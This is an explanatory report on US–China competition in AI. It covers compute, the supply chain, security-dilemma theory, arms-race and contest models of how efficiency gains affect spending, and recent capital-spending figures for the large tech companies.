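# The US–China AI race and its effect on investment and export controls

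## What are the United States and China competing over?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat staying ahead as a matter of national security. They compete over the most capable AI models, the chips, data centres and electricity those models need, and how fast AI spreads through each country's economy and armed forces. In 2017 China's government planned to catch up with the leading AI nations by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). President Donald Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) described America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. He later tied US leadership in AI to "national and economic security" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial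 Intelligence* (2025).

According to JPMorganChase, the US government is betting that the best models will bring a strategic advantage that no rival can overturn, and American investors have backed that bet with abundant private capital. The Chinese government gives more weight to adoption. It wants cheap, good-enough models, many of them free to download, to be used throughout Chinese industry and in export markets.

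On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The order uses the existing legal definition of AI and does not change statutes, regulations or contracts, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* (2026). Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The White House said that China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to the term at a summit in Washington that month, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Usage is still mixed. In December Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on a single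 State Department page. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, whereas "super intelligence" in a US document from late 2026 may mean only an ordinary chatbot.

### Frontier models and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The threshold changes with every release, and nobody has defined it in a way that outsiders can check. In June 2026 the US government made a group of agencies, including the National Security Agency, responsible for deciding which models qualify by testing new ones against a secret benchmark, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Private companies build nearly all of these models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American developers, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are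 among the leading Chinese ones.

Building a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, meaning the computing capacity used to train and run AI: chips, the data centres that hold them and the power they draw. The reason lies in how training works. A model of this kind is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), compares its guess about each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to make the next guess better. Engineers estimate the total arithmetic with a simple rule:

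C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters used for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Making a guess takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the correction takes about four more.

By the rule, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the scale of the largest open models of 2024, needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A high-end AI chip of that period performed perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a single chip would have needed close to 3,000 years. A cluster of 16,000 such chips could finish in a little over two months. Developers have since trained models with considerably more compute.

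Running the model takes less arithmetic per token than training it, about 2 × N operations, because the network makes predictions without adjusting its weights. But that arithmetic is repeated with every use. Once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, running it has taken as much arithmetic as training did. A popular model can pass that point quickly, especially when people give it long tasks in which it writes pages of intermediate reasoning.

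An efficiency gain is any improvement in algorithms, chips or operations that yields the same AI capability for less money or compute. For example, a better training method might reach the same ability with fewer parameters, which makes the model cheaper to train and use. The best-known case is DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. According to JPMorganChase, R1's performance and training efficiency showed that the gap between American and Chinese AI was much narrower than many observers had assumed.

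### The supply chain

Compute is a physical product, and a small number of firms make its essential parts.

| Step | What it contributes | Who dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The layout of processors that do many calculations at once | Nvidia (United States) |
| Fabrication | Turning the design into working silicon | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks of memory beside the processor, which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) |
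| Lithography machines | Printing the tiny circuit patterns on silicon | ASML (Netherlands), the only commercial supplier of the most advanced type |
| Servers | Joining chips, memory, cooling and network links into machines | Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta |
| Data centres | Housing thousands of servers and connecting them to work as one | US companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta |
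| Power | Running and cooling the servers | China, which generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States |

China has its own firms at most of these steps, most prominently Huawei in chip design and SMIC in fabrication. Foreign suppliers are harder to replace than they would be for an ordinary commodity. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues that a country importing oil can buy from many sellers, whereas several layers of the AI supply chain have one or two suppliers and no near-term substitute. It concludes that no state outside the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer, however much it spends.

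The United States leads in chip design and data centres, but its companies depend on factories in Taiwan and South Korea and on Dutch chipmaking machines. Its power to cut China off therefore depends partly on the cooperation of other governments. China, in turn, has a hold over the critical minerals that electronics manufacturers need, and JPMorganChase says this dependence has made Washington reluctant to retaliate in trade disputes. The bank considers hardware America's clearest advantage and says China's advantage in energy is growing.

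### Arms races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, rivals increase their capability in response to each other, each trying to stay ahead or avoid falling behind. Two countries that modernise at the same time for their own reasons may spend just as much, but they are not in an arms race, because neither would spend less if the other stopped. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) makes the same distinction between reciprocal competition and parallel modernisation.

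Rivals can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack. Political scientists explain this with the security dilemma: steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. John Herz identified the basic idea in 1950, according to *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), and the standard treatment is Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In one of Jervis's examples, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any navy that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

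Jervis also reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 that applies this reasoning to an investment, a proposed railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a railway there, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent "a good deal of money" and be "no better off". The memorandum recommended building. Jervis points out that it omitted the possibility of neither side building, which biased the comparison.

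In Jervis's theory, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether attack is easier than defence. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attack, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the race stabilises. The second is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a country can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. Fear also makes the dilemma worse, because the more a government expects to lose by holding back while its rival goes ahead, the less willing it is to wait for proof of hostile intent. Jervis cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a Soviet lead and supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

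### How far AI fits the pattern

AI already has military and intelligence uses. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System combines intelligence data and suggests targets. Before the American strikes on Iran in February 2026, it helped planners select more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, according to Späth. He adds that in an earlier test, a 20-person targeting team using the system worked as fast as the 2,000-person team that the United States used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

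Defensive AI is also hard to separate from offensive AI. Anthropic's Mythos model can find software flaws that human experts have missed. A defender can use it to repair those flaws and an attacker to exploit them, so JPMorganChase treats it as both an advance in software assurance and a cyber capability. A data centre full of AI chips also looks much the same whether it serves customers or an intelligence agency. Whether AI favours attack or defence overall is less clear. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that the war in Ukraine is arguably evidence that it favours defence, since cheap drones have made massed armoured assaults ruinously expensive.

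US officials also fear that China could gain a decisive lead in AI. JPMorganChase writes that US policy under President Biden leaned towards denying China technology because officials assumed that artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities, was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China got there first. Similar fears persist under Trump. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, saying that "speed wins" in military AI. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to accelerate "America's military AI dominance", according to the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame.

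How much a lead matters is uncertain. Späth calls the contest between the two countries "first-past-the-post", but he also finds that open models have consistently caught up with the frontier within months. If that continues, being first gives a decisive advantage only if the leader can do something in those months that the follower cannot undo.

AI differs from a weapons programme in that companies develop most of it for civilian customers and sell it for profit. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology, wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), "There is no AI arms race." According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, he argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a countable weapon, and that military spending on it has grown far more slowly than spending does in a true arms race. He sees something closer to an ordinary security dilemma. *The Nuclear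 Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars broadly agree with him about AI competition as a whole, but accept that it could contain an arms race in military applications. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that the two countries do not yet apply the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race to AI.

Some of this evidence is dated. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* says that the leading companies are not building weapons, but according to Späth, Anthropic's commercial model Claude was part of the Maven system that American planners used against Iran. Military budgets are also a poor measure of rivalry when private firms pay for most of the build-up. JPMorganChase estimates that US firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, much of it capital spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and chips. National rivalry could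 in principle drive this spending without appearing in a defence budget, but commercial competition alone could also explain it.

If commercial demand drives AI spending, it should follow what companies expect to earn. If rivalry between the United States and China drives it, each country's spending should respond to the other's progress, even where the expected profit has not changed.

### Government policy and the question of cost

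Governments can change spending through industrial policy and export controls. Industrial policy helps a country move faster by building up chosen industries through subsidies, loans, equity stakes, procurement or easier permits. Export controls slow a rival by requiring a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to certain countries or users. Since 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. A customer may still be able to use a restricted chip without importing it through remote access, which means using a chip in another country over a network, usually by renting it.

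Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres to monitor, restrict or direct AI development. Export controls are one form of it. Another would be an agreement between governments to inspect each other's large data centres. Compute is easier to control than algorithms, which anyone can copy in seconds, because advanced chips come from a handful of factories and a large data centre needs as much power as a city.

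If the United States and China each want better AI than the other, efficiency gains could reduce what they spend, leave it unchanged or increase it. A hospital that wants an AI system to transcribe its doctors' notes has a fixed need, so if the price of that service halves, the hospital can keep the savings. But a country that wants to be ahead of its rival has a target that depends on what the rival builds, and the same efficiency gain may be available to both.

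## What do arms-race models predict about spending when technology gets cheaper?

When a technology gets cheaper for both rivals, arms-race models predict that spending can fall, stay the same or rise, depending on what each side reacts to and what it gains by being ahead. The dollar figures in the examples are round numbers, not estimates of what either country spends.

### Richardson's reaction equations

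Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was a British physicist and a Quaker. While serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War, he began to describe the causes of war in equations. His model of an arms race has one equation for each country:

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = l·x − b·y + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, usually measured by yearly military spending, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The number k is how strongly the first country reacts to the second country's arms. "Fatigue", a, is how much the first country's existing arms slow further increases. "Grievance", g, is a constant push to arm that would exist even if the rival had no weapons. The letters l, b and h are the corresponding numbers for the second country.

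Take two identical countries with a = 0.5 and g = 10, and count spending in billions of dollars a year. Suppose k = 0.3 and each country now spends $30 billion. The rival's arms add 9 to the growth of spending, fatigue takes away 15 and grievance adds 10, so each country is raising its spending by $4 billion a year. As spending climbs, fatigue grows faster than the reaction does, and growth stops when the three terms add up to zero:

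x = g / (a − k)

Each country's spending settles at $50 billion (10 / 0.2) when k = 0.3 and at $100 billion when k = 0.4. If the countries ignored each other (k = 0), each would spend $20 billion, so four-fifths of the spending at k = 0.4 is a reaction to the other side. Once k reaches 0.5, the reaction cancels out fatigue and spending grows without limit. When the two countries differ, spending settles only if the product of their fatigue rates (a·b) is greater than the product of their reaction rates (k·l).

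The equations contain no term for efficiency, and Richardson did not pin down what x and y measure. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that spending is an input, and that countries differ in how much capability they get for it. Suppose an efficiency gain gives both countries more capability per dollar. Starting from k = 0.3 and spending of $50 billion, what happens next depends on how one reads the equations:

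- If each country reacts to its rival's spending, nothing in the equations changes. Each still spends $50 billion and gets more capability for it.
- If each country reacts to its rival's capability, while its own fatigue still comes from the dollars it spends, every dollar now provokes a stronger reaction. A 20 percent efficiency gain works like a rise in k from 0.3 to 0.36, and spending goes up to about $71 billion. A gain of two-thirds brings k to 0.5, and spending grows without limit.
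- If reaction, fatigue and grievance all depend on capability, each country settles at the same capability as before and pays less for it. Doubling efficiency cuts spending to $25 billion.

The last two cases differ only in what fatigue means. Smith notes that the fatigue term, a, could stand for economic exhaustion (as Richardson intended), the speed at which a country moves towards the level of arms it wants, or bureaucratic inertia. The equation has the same form in each case. But exhaustion depends on cost, so a country can react more when technology gets cheaper. A country moving towards a desired level of capability can reach it for less money.

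Some policies have looked like Richardson's equations. Before the First World War, Britain aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. Richardson thought his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### The contest model

In a contest model, each side deliberately chooses how much effort to put into winning a prize, and its chance of winning depends on its effort relative to its rival's. The economist Gordon Tullock published the best-known version in 1980, in a study of people competing for political favours. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) applies contest models to wars, lawsuits and lobbying.

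Suppose side 1 spends x1 dollars and gets a1 units of capability per dollar (so a now stands for efficiency, no longer for fatigue). Its capability is a1·x1. Winning is worth V1 dollars to it. Side 2 has x2, a2 and V2. Side 1's chance of winning is its share of total capability:

p1 = a1·x1 / (a1·x1 + a2·x2)

Side 1 pays for its capability whether it wins or loses, so its expected gain is V1·p1 − x1. It should keep spending until one more dollar raises the expected prize by exactly one dollar. The same goes for side 2. Differentiating each side's expected gain gives two conditions:

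V1·a1·a2·x2 / (a1·x1 + a2·x2)² = 1

V2·a1·a2·x1 / (a1·x1 + a2·x2)² = 1

Since both left-hand sides equal 1, V1·x2 = V2·x1. Each side therefore spends in proportion to what winning is worth to it, however efficient it is. Replacing x2 with x1·V2/V1 in the first condition and solving for x1 gives side 1's spending in equilibrium, the point where neither side can do better by changing its spending alone:

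x1 = a1·a2·V1²·V2 / (a1·V1 + a2·V2)²

For side 2, the numerator becomes a1·a2·V1·V2². *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) solves the problem for any number of players, using a cost per unit of effort instead of efficiency. With two players and a cost of 1/a per unit, its solution gives the same spending.

When the two sides are equal, the formula shrinks to V/4. Efficiency cancels out.

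If V = $400 billion, each side spends $100 billion and has an even chance of winning. Another $1 billion would then raise a side's chance by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $1 billion, so neither side gains by spending more. If both were spending only $50 billion, another $1 billion would raise a side's chance by about half a percentage point, which is worth $2 billion, so both would want to spend more.

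If efficiency doubles on both sides, each dollar buys twice as much capability, but the rival has twice as much capability too. An extra $1 billion therefore still raises a side's chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point. Each side keeps spending $100 billion, capability doubles and the odds stay even. Doubling V to $800 billion, by contrast, doubles each side's spending to $200 billion.

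The cancellation also holds when the sides are unequal, because multiplying a1 and a2 by the same number leaves spending in the general formula unchanged for any V1 and V2. If winning is worth $800 billion to side 1 and $400 billion to side 2, and they are equally efficient, side 1 spends about $178 billion and side 2 about $89 billion. Those amounts stay the same if both sides get the same proportional efficiency gain. Spending does change if only one side becomes more efficient, which matters for export controls.

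The contest is wasteful for both sides. With V = $400 billion, each side expects to win $200 billion and spends $100 billion. If both could agree to spend nothing and split the prize, each would keep $200 billion. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) explain in *Economics of Conflict* that such an agreement does not hold on its own, because if one side spends nothing, the other can almost certainly take the prize by spending very little. An efficiency gain does not make either side better off, because each still expects to net $100 billion.

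The contest model also describes a kind of reaction very different from Richardson's. For equally efficient sides that value the prize equally, side 1's best reply to its rival's spending is

x1 = √(V·x2) − x2

With V = $400 billion, if the rival spends $100 billion, side 1's best reply is to spend $100 billion too. If the rival spends $110 billion or $90 billion instead, the best reply is still almost $100 billion. But if the rival cuts its spending to $1 billion, the best reply falls to $19 billion. So rivalry can account for nearly all of the spending even when neither side visibly reacts to small changes by the other.

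### How decisive the contest is

A contest is more decisive when a given advantage in capability brings a larger advantage in the odds. Economists add this to the model by raising each side's capability to a power m:

p1 = (a1·x1)^m / [(a1·x1)^m + (a2·x2)^m]

A higher m means luck plays a smaller part. A side with twice its rival's capability wins about 59 percent of the time when m = 0.5, 67 percent when m = 1, and 80 percent when m = 2. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that two equal sides each spend m·V/4, which again does not depend on efficiency. In a $400 billion contest, raising m from 0.5 to 1 increases each side's spending from $50 billion to $100 billion.

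A contest over AI would be more decisive, with a higher m, if a small lead could turn into a large one, for example because the leader's models sped up its research. The value of m would be low if the follower always caught up within months.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that the odds follow the ratio of the two sides' capabilities. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a version in which the odds follow the difference. If capabilities grow from 20 units against 10 to 40 against 20, the odds stay the same under the ratio version but become more lopsided under the difference version, because the lead has grown from 10 units to 20. Under the difference version, cheaper capability therefore has the same effect as a more decisive contest, and it gives both sides a reason to spend more. Economists have used this version less, partly because in the basic model it has no equilibrium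 in which each side settles on a definite amount. The prediction about spending depends on whether ratios or differences matter in AI, which is an open question.

### Caring about the size of the lead

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make the gap itself the thing that countries care about. With c1 and c2 for the two countries' capabilities, country 1's security is

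U1 = c1 − ψ·c2

ψ is a positive number that measures how much a rival's capability hurts a country. Catalini and colleagues use the formula to argue that rivals will neglect safety, because a country that slows down to make its AI safer falls behind. They leave out the cost of capability, so the formula needs a term for that cost before it can predict spending.

The simplest addition is a cost that rises faster than spending does. The first few billion dollars may come from projects that nobody will miss, and later billions from things people value more. Let the burden of spending x billion dollars be x²/200. The burden of one more billion is then x/100, which is small at first and reaches a full billion dollars' worth at x = 100. If both countries get a units of capability per billion dollars, and a unit of security is worth $1 billion, country 1 maximises

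U1 = a·x1 − ψ·a·x2 − x1²/200

If the first country spends x1 billion dollars with efficiency a, each extra billion adds a benefit of a and a cost of x1/100. It stops when the two are equal, at x1 = 100·a. With a = 1, it spends $100 billion. If efficiency doubles to a = 2, it spends $200 billion and its capability quadruples.

The amount country 1 should spend does not depend on its rival's capability (x2) or on how much it cares about that capability (ψ), because it cannot do anything about the loss that capability causes. A country that did not care about its rival at all (ψ = 0) would spend exactly as much. Each country's build-up harms the other, but neither is responding to the other, so this is parallel modernisation rather than an arms race. A rise in AI spending after an efficiency gain is therefore not, on its own, evidence of rivalry.

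Greater efficiency can make both countries worse off. With ψ = 1, the two leads cancel and only the burden remains, which rises from $50 billion to $200 billion for each country when efficiency doubles.

This independence comes from the assumption that every unit of lead is equally valuable. If each further step behind does more harm than the last, a rival's progress makes a country's own capability more valuable, which gives the country a reason to respond.

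### A fixed capability target

A country may also want only a fixed amount of capability. If it needs 100 units and each unit costs $1 billion, it spends $100 billion. If efficiency doubles, it spends $50 billion, just as a hospital with a fixed number of doctors' notes to transcribe spends less when transcription gets cheaper.

Nuclear deterrence came close to having a fixed target. Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980), in *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, quote the former Pentagon official Alain Enthoven and his co-author Wayne Smith on "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union even after absorbing a surprise attack. American planners aimed for the level of destruction they considered necessary and no more, but the number of missiles they needed depended on how many a Soviet attack could destroy. Enthoven and Smith expected each side to offset whatever the other did to weaken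 its deterrent, and called this "action-reaction" central to any theory of an arms race. So even when a country's goal is fixed, the number of weapons it needs can rise with its rival's capability.

The models differ both in what they predict after an efficiency gain and in how one side responds to the other:

| Model | Spending when efficiency doubles on both sides | Response to a small rise in the rival's spending |
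|---|---|---|
| Richardson, reacting to spending | Unchanged | Spends more |
| Richardson, reacting to capability, with fatigue from cost | Rises, possibly without limit | Spends more |
| Richardson, with every term in capability | Halves | Spends more |
| Contest between equal sides | Unchanged | Almost none |
| Lead over the rival, with rising costs | Rises (doubles in the example) | None |
| Fixed capability target | Halves | None |

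A pure contest model can explain why spending on AI does not fall as AI gets cheaper, but not why spending rises. Each side would like to keep the savings, but would fall behind if it did so while its rival reinvested.

Spending rises only if something else changes. The stakes could go up, either because governments come to believe that more depends on winning or because the efficiency gain makes winning more valuable. If doubling everyone's capability raised V from $400 billion to $600 billion, each side would spend $150 billion instead of $100 billion. The contest could also become more decisive. Or spending could rise for reasons outside the contest, such as commercial demand or the rebound effect, in which people use more of a resource when efficiency makes it cheaper.

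### Tests on military spending

Economists and political scientists have spent decades checking whether rival countries' military budgets really do react to each other. The results are weak.

Richardson ran the first test of his model himself. He found that the military spending of the two alliances that went to war in 1914 had grown exponentially between 1908 and 1914, and took this as support for the model. Smith explains that this is poor evidence because exponential growth, though one solution of Richardson's equations, can also occur when two countries aren't reacting to each other. Each could have a military-industrial lobby that keeps pushing its budget up, or both could be responding to a third country.

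The domestic explanation has considerable support. Kugler and colleagues describe a body of research in which each defence budget starts from the previous one. Military organisations and their political allies push for increases, and competition with other departments for limited money keeps the increases small. On this account, foreign rivals have only a minor influence from year to year.

Later researchers estimated Richardson's equations directly. They used yearly figures for two countries to test whether one country's spending helped explain changes in the other's, after allowing for each country's own past spending. This requires many choices, such as whether to use the logarithm of spending or its share of national income, which exchange rates to use, how long a delay to allow before a reaction, and which outside factors to control for. Smith warns that the results can be sensitive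 to these choices, and that a researcher can keep trying combinations until one confirms what they already believed.

He reports that most surveys of this work find only limited evidence of a stable reaction. One of the better results came from India and Pakistan, whose spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted a Richardson-type process fairly well. The pattern seemed to break down after 1997, around the time both became nuclear powers. *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) found a long-run statistical link between the two countries' military spending, but not the one Richardson's equations would produce. It describes earlier attempts to estimate such models as generally unsuccessful.

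Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, argue that how strongly rivals react to each other is unlikely to stay constant over time, and that most of the evidence supports this. Data from many countries can still give an average effect, which may be enough to estimate what one country's build-up costs its neighbours, but it is of little use for predicting how a particular pair of rivals will behave next year.

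This is evidence against equations with fixed coefficients, but much weaker evidence against rivalry itself. In a contest between equals, a government's best response to a small change in its rival's budget is to leave its own almost unchanged, so a test for year-by-year reactions could find nothing even where rivalry accounts for most of the spending. The test could also find a reaction where there is none. If both governments decide in the same year that the stakes have doubled, their spending will rise together even though neither is reacting to the other's budget.

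Anyone who looks for evidence of a race in AI spending will face the same problem. The contest model implies that large changes are more informative than small ones. Examples of large changes include a rival dropping out or a sudden shift in what a government thinks it would lose by coming second.

### What the models leave out

All of these models have two players, and adding more changes their predictions. Díaz-García and colleagues' solution implies that three equal contestants for a $400 billion prize each spend about $89 billion. Each spends less than it would with one rival, but total spending rises from $200 billion to $267 billion. The solution also gives some reason to concentrate on two countries, because if the two leading contestants are equal, a third stays out once its cost per unit of capability, relative to what winning is worth to it, is at least twice theirs. Richardson's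 equations become less predictable with three countries, because the three together can be unstable even when each pair is stable. Dunne and Smith conclude that studies of two rivals must consider the wider strategic setting.

The models also treat each player as a single decision-maker. Garfinkel and Skaperdas set aside the problem of how the members of a group agree on what to do. That simplification is tolerable for a government buying missiles, but it is a much bigger one for American AI, where private companies do most of the spending and compete with each other as well as with China. A company deciding whether to build a data centre compares its own costs with its own revenue. National stakes affect that decision only if something such as a subsidy or a military contract changes those costs or that revenue.

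The contest model also assumes that each side knows what winning is worth. Nobody knows this for AI, and spending is very sensitive to it. If both sides believe that a $400 billion prize is worth $800 billion, each spends $200 billion, and together they spend all $400 billion that the prize is actually worth. The decisiveness of the contest is just as hard to estimate. When Garfinkel and Skaperdas reviewed the field in 2006, they knew of no attempt to estimate from data how arms affect the chances of winning.

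The basic model also assumes a single contest in which the only danger is losing. Recent models of AI development let the race run over time and add a shared risk of catastrophe, which can give rivals a reason to slow down. They include *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026).

For AI spending, the most serious omission from contest models is profit. In these models, money spent on capability brings only a better chance at the prize. Skaperdas and Vaidya reserve the term "pure conflict" for cases in which the effort benefits no one outside the contest. An AI data centre can serve paying customers whether or not its country is ahead. If every dollar of spending brought back 50 cents in revenue, the net cost of competing would halve, and each side in the $400 billion contest would spend $200 billion instead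 of $100 billion.

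## Why has spending kept rising while AI became more efficient?

Spending on AI has kept rising because demand has grown faster than costs have fallen. A given level of AI capability costs companies a small fraction of what it did two or three years ago, but they use far more AI, and developers keep training larger frontier models. Competition between equal rivals cannot explain the steep rise on its own, because an efficiency gain that both share should leave their spending level.

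### What the companies spend

Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta totaled just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was also 84 percent of what they spent in all of 2024.

| Company | Capital spending, July to September 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
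| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +30% | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | +84% | $720–740 billion |

Press reports match the quarterly figures for Google's parent company Alphabet (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), Microsoft (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*) and Meta (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Amazon's figure depends on what is counted. Fitzgerald includes finance leases, under which a company takes on equipment and pays for it over time. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, puts Amazon's spending at $75.9 billion, which would lower the four-company total to about $207 billion.

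The spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money their operations bring in minus their capital spending, was $62 billion over 12 months, down 70 percent from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon accounts for almost two-fifths of that fall. Amazon (2026) reported that its operations brought in $168.3 billion over the 12 months, 29 percent more than the year before. But its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, mainly for AI, and its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

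Capital spending is an imperfect measure of spending on AI. Amazon's $220 billion plan for 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, also covers robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for about two-thirds of its capital spending in the third quarter. Some of the increase also reflects higher prices for parts. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that about three-quarters of Microsoft's spending went on short-lived assets, mostly processors, and included higher costs for memory and storage.

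Other AI spending is missing from the totals. Meta owns only 20 percent of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying to lease them in 2028 and 2029, according to Fitzgerald.

Gerut cites Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who expects capital spending across the technology sector to keep rising, from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Amazon and Google have told investors they will spend considerably more in 2027.

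Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Tencent's capital spending was 76.8 billion yuan (about $11 billion) in 2024. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) in 2026, only slightly more than in 2025. Amazon's budget for 2026 is more than nine times ByteDance's and about 12 times the yearly average of Alibaba's plan. These figures understate China's total, because state-owned telecoms companies and local governments also build data centres. Spending is also lower partly because US export controls keep Chinese firms from buying the best chips.

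### How much compute the money buys

Compute has grown faster than spending. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It estimates that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge of orders for Nvidia's H100 chip. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

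The largest sites have grown faster still. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. One recent record-holder, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the compute of roughly 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and capital costs of $35 billion, according to Epoch AI.

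Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

Companies that develop models without owning many data centres have increased their spending even more steeply. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Much of this money is rent paid to cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so adding it to their capital spending would count some of the same chips twice.

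### How fast AI gets cheaper

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper mainly because better algorithms need less compute and better chips provide more compute per dollar. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared more than 200 results from language models released between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The central estimate is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain per year. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023) found that chip performance per dollar doubled about every 2.1 years, a 1.4-fold gain per year.

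Multiplied together, the two estimates imply that training costs fall about 3.9-fold a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $26 million in a year and less than $7 million in two. The combined rate is only a rough guide because the estimates come from different periods and the algorithmic one is very uncertain.

The best models have become more expensive to train. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute every year, the cost of the largest training runs rises about 3.6-fold a year. A company can match last year's best model for far less than last year's leader spent, but it has to spend far more than that leader did to build this year's best model.

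Prices for using AI have fallen even faster than the cost of training it. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) cites an analysis by the investor Guido Appenzeller, who tracked the cheapest model that could reach a fixed test score. Between November 2021 and late 2024, the price of such a model fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens, a thousandfold drop in three years, or about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's estimates range from ninefold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance, so any single figure for the fall in AI prices partly reflects the choice of test.

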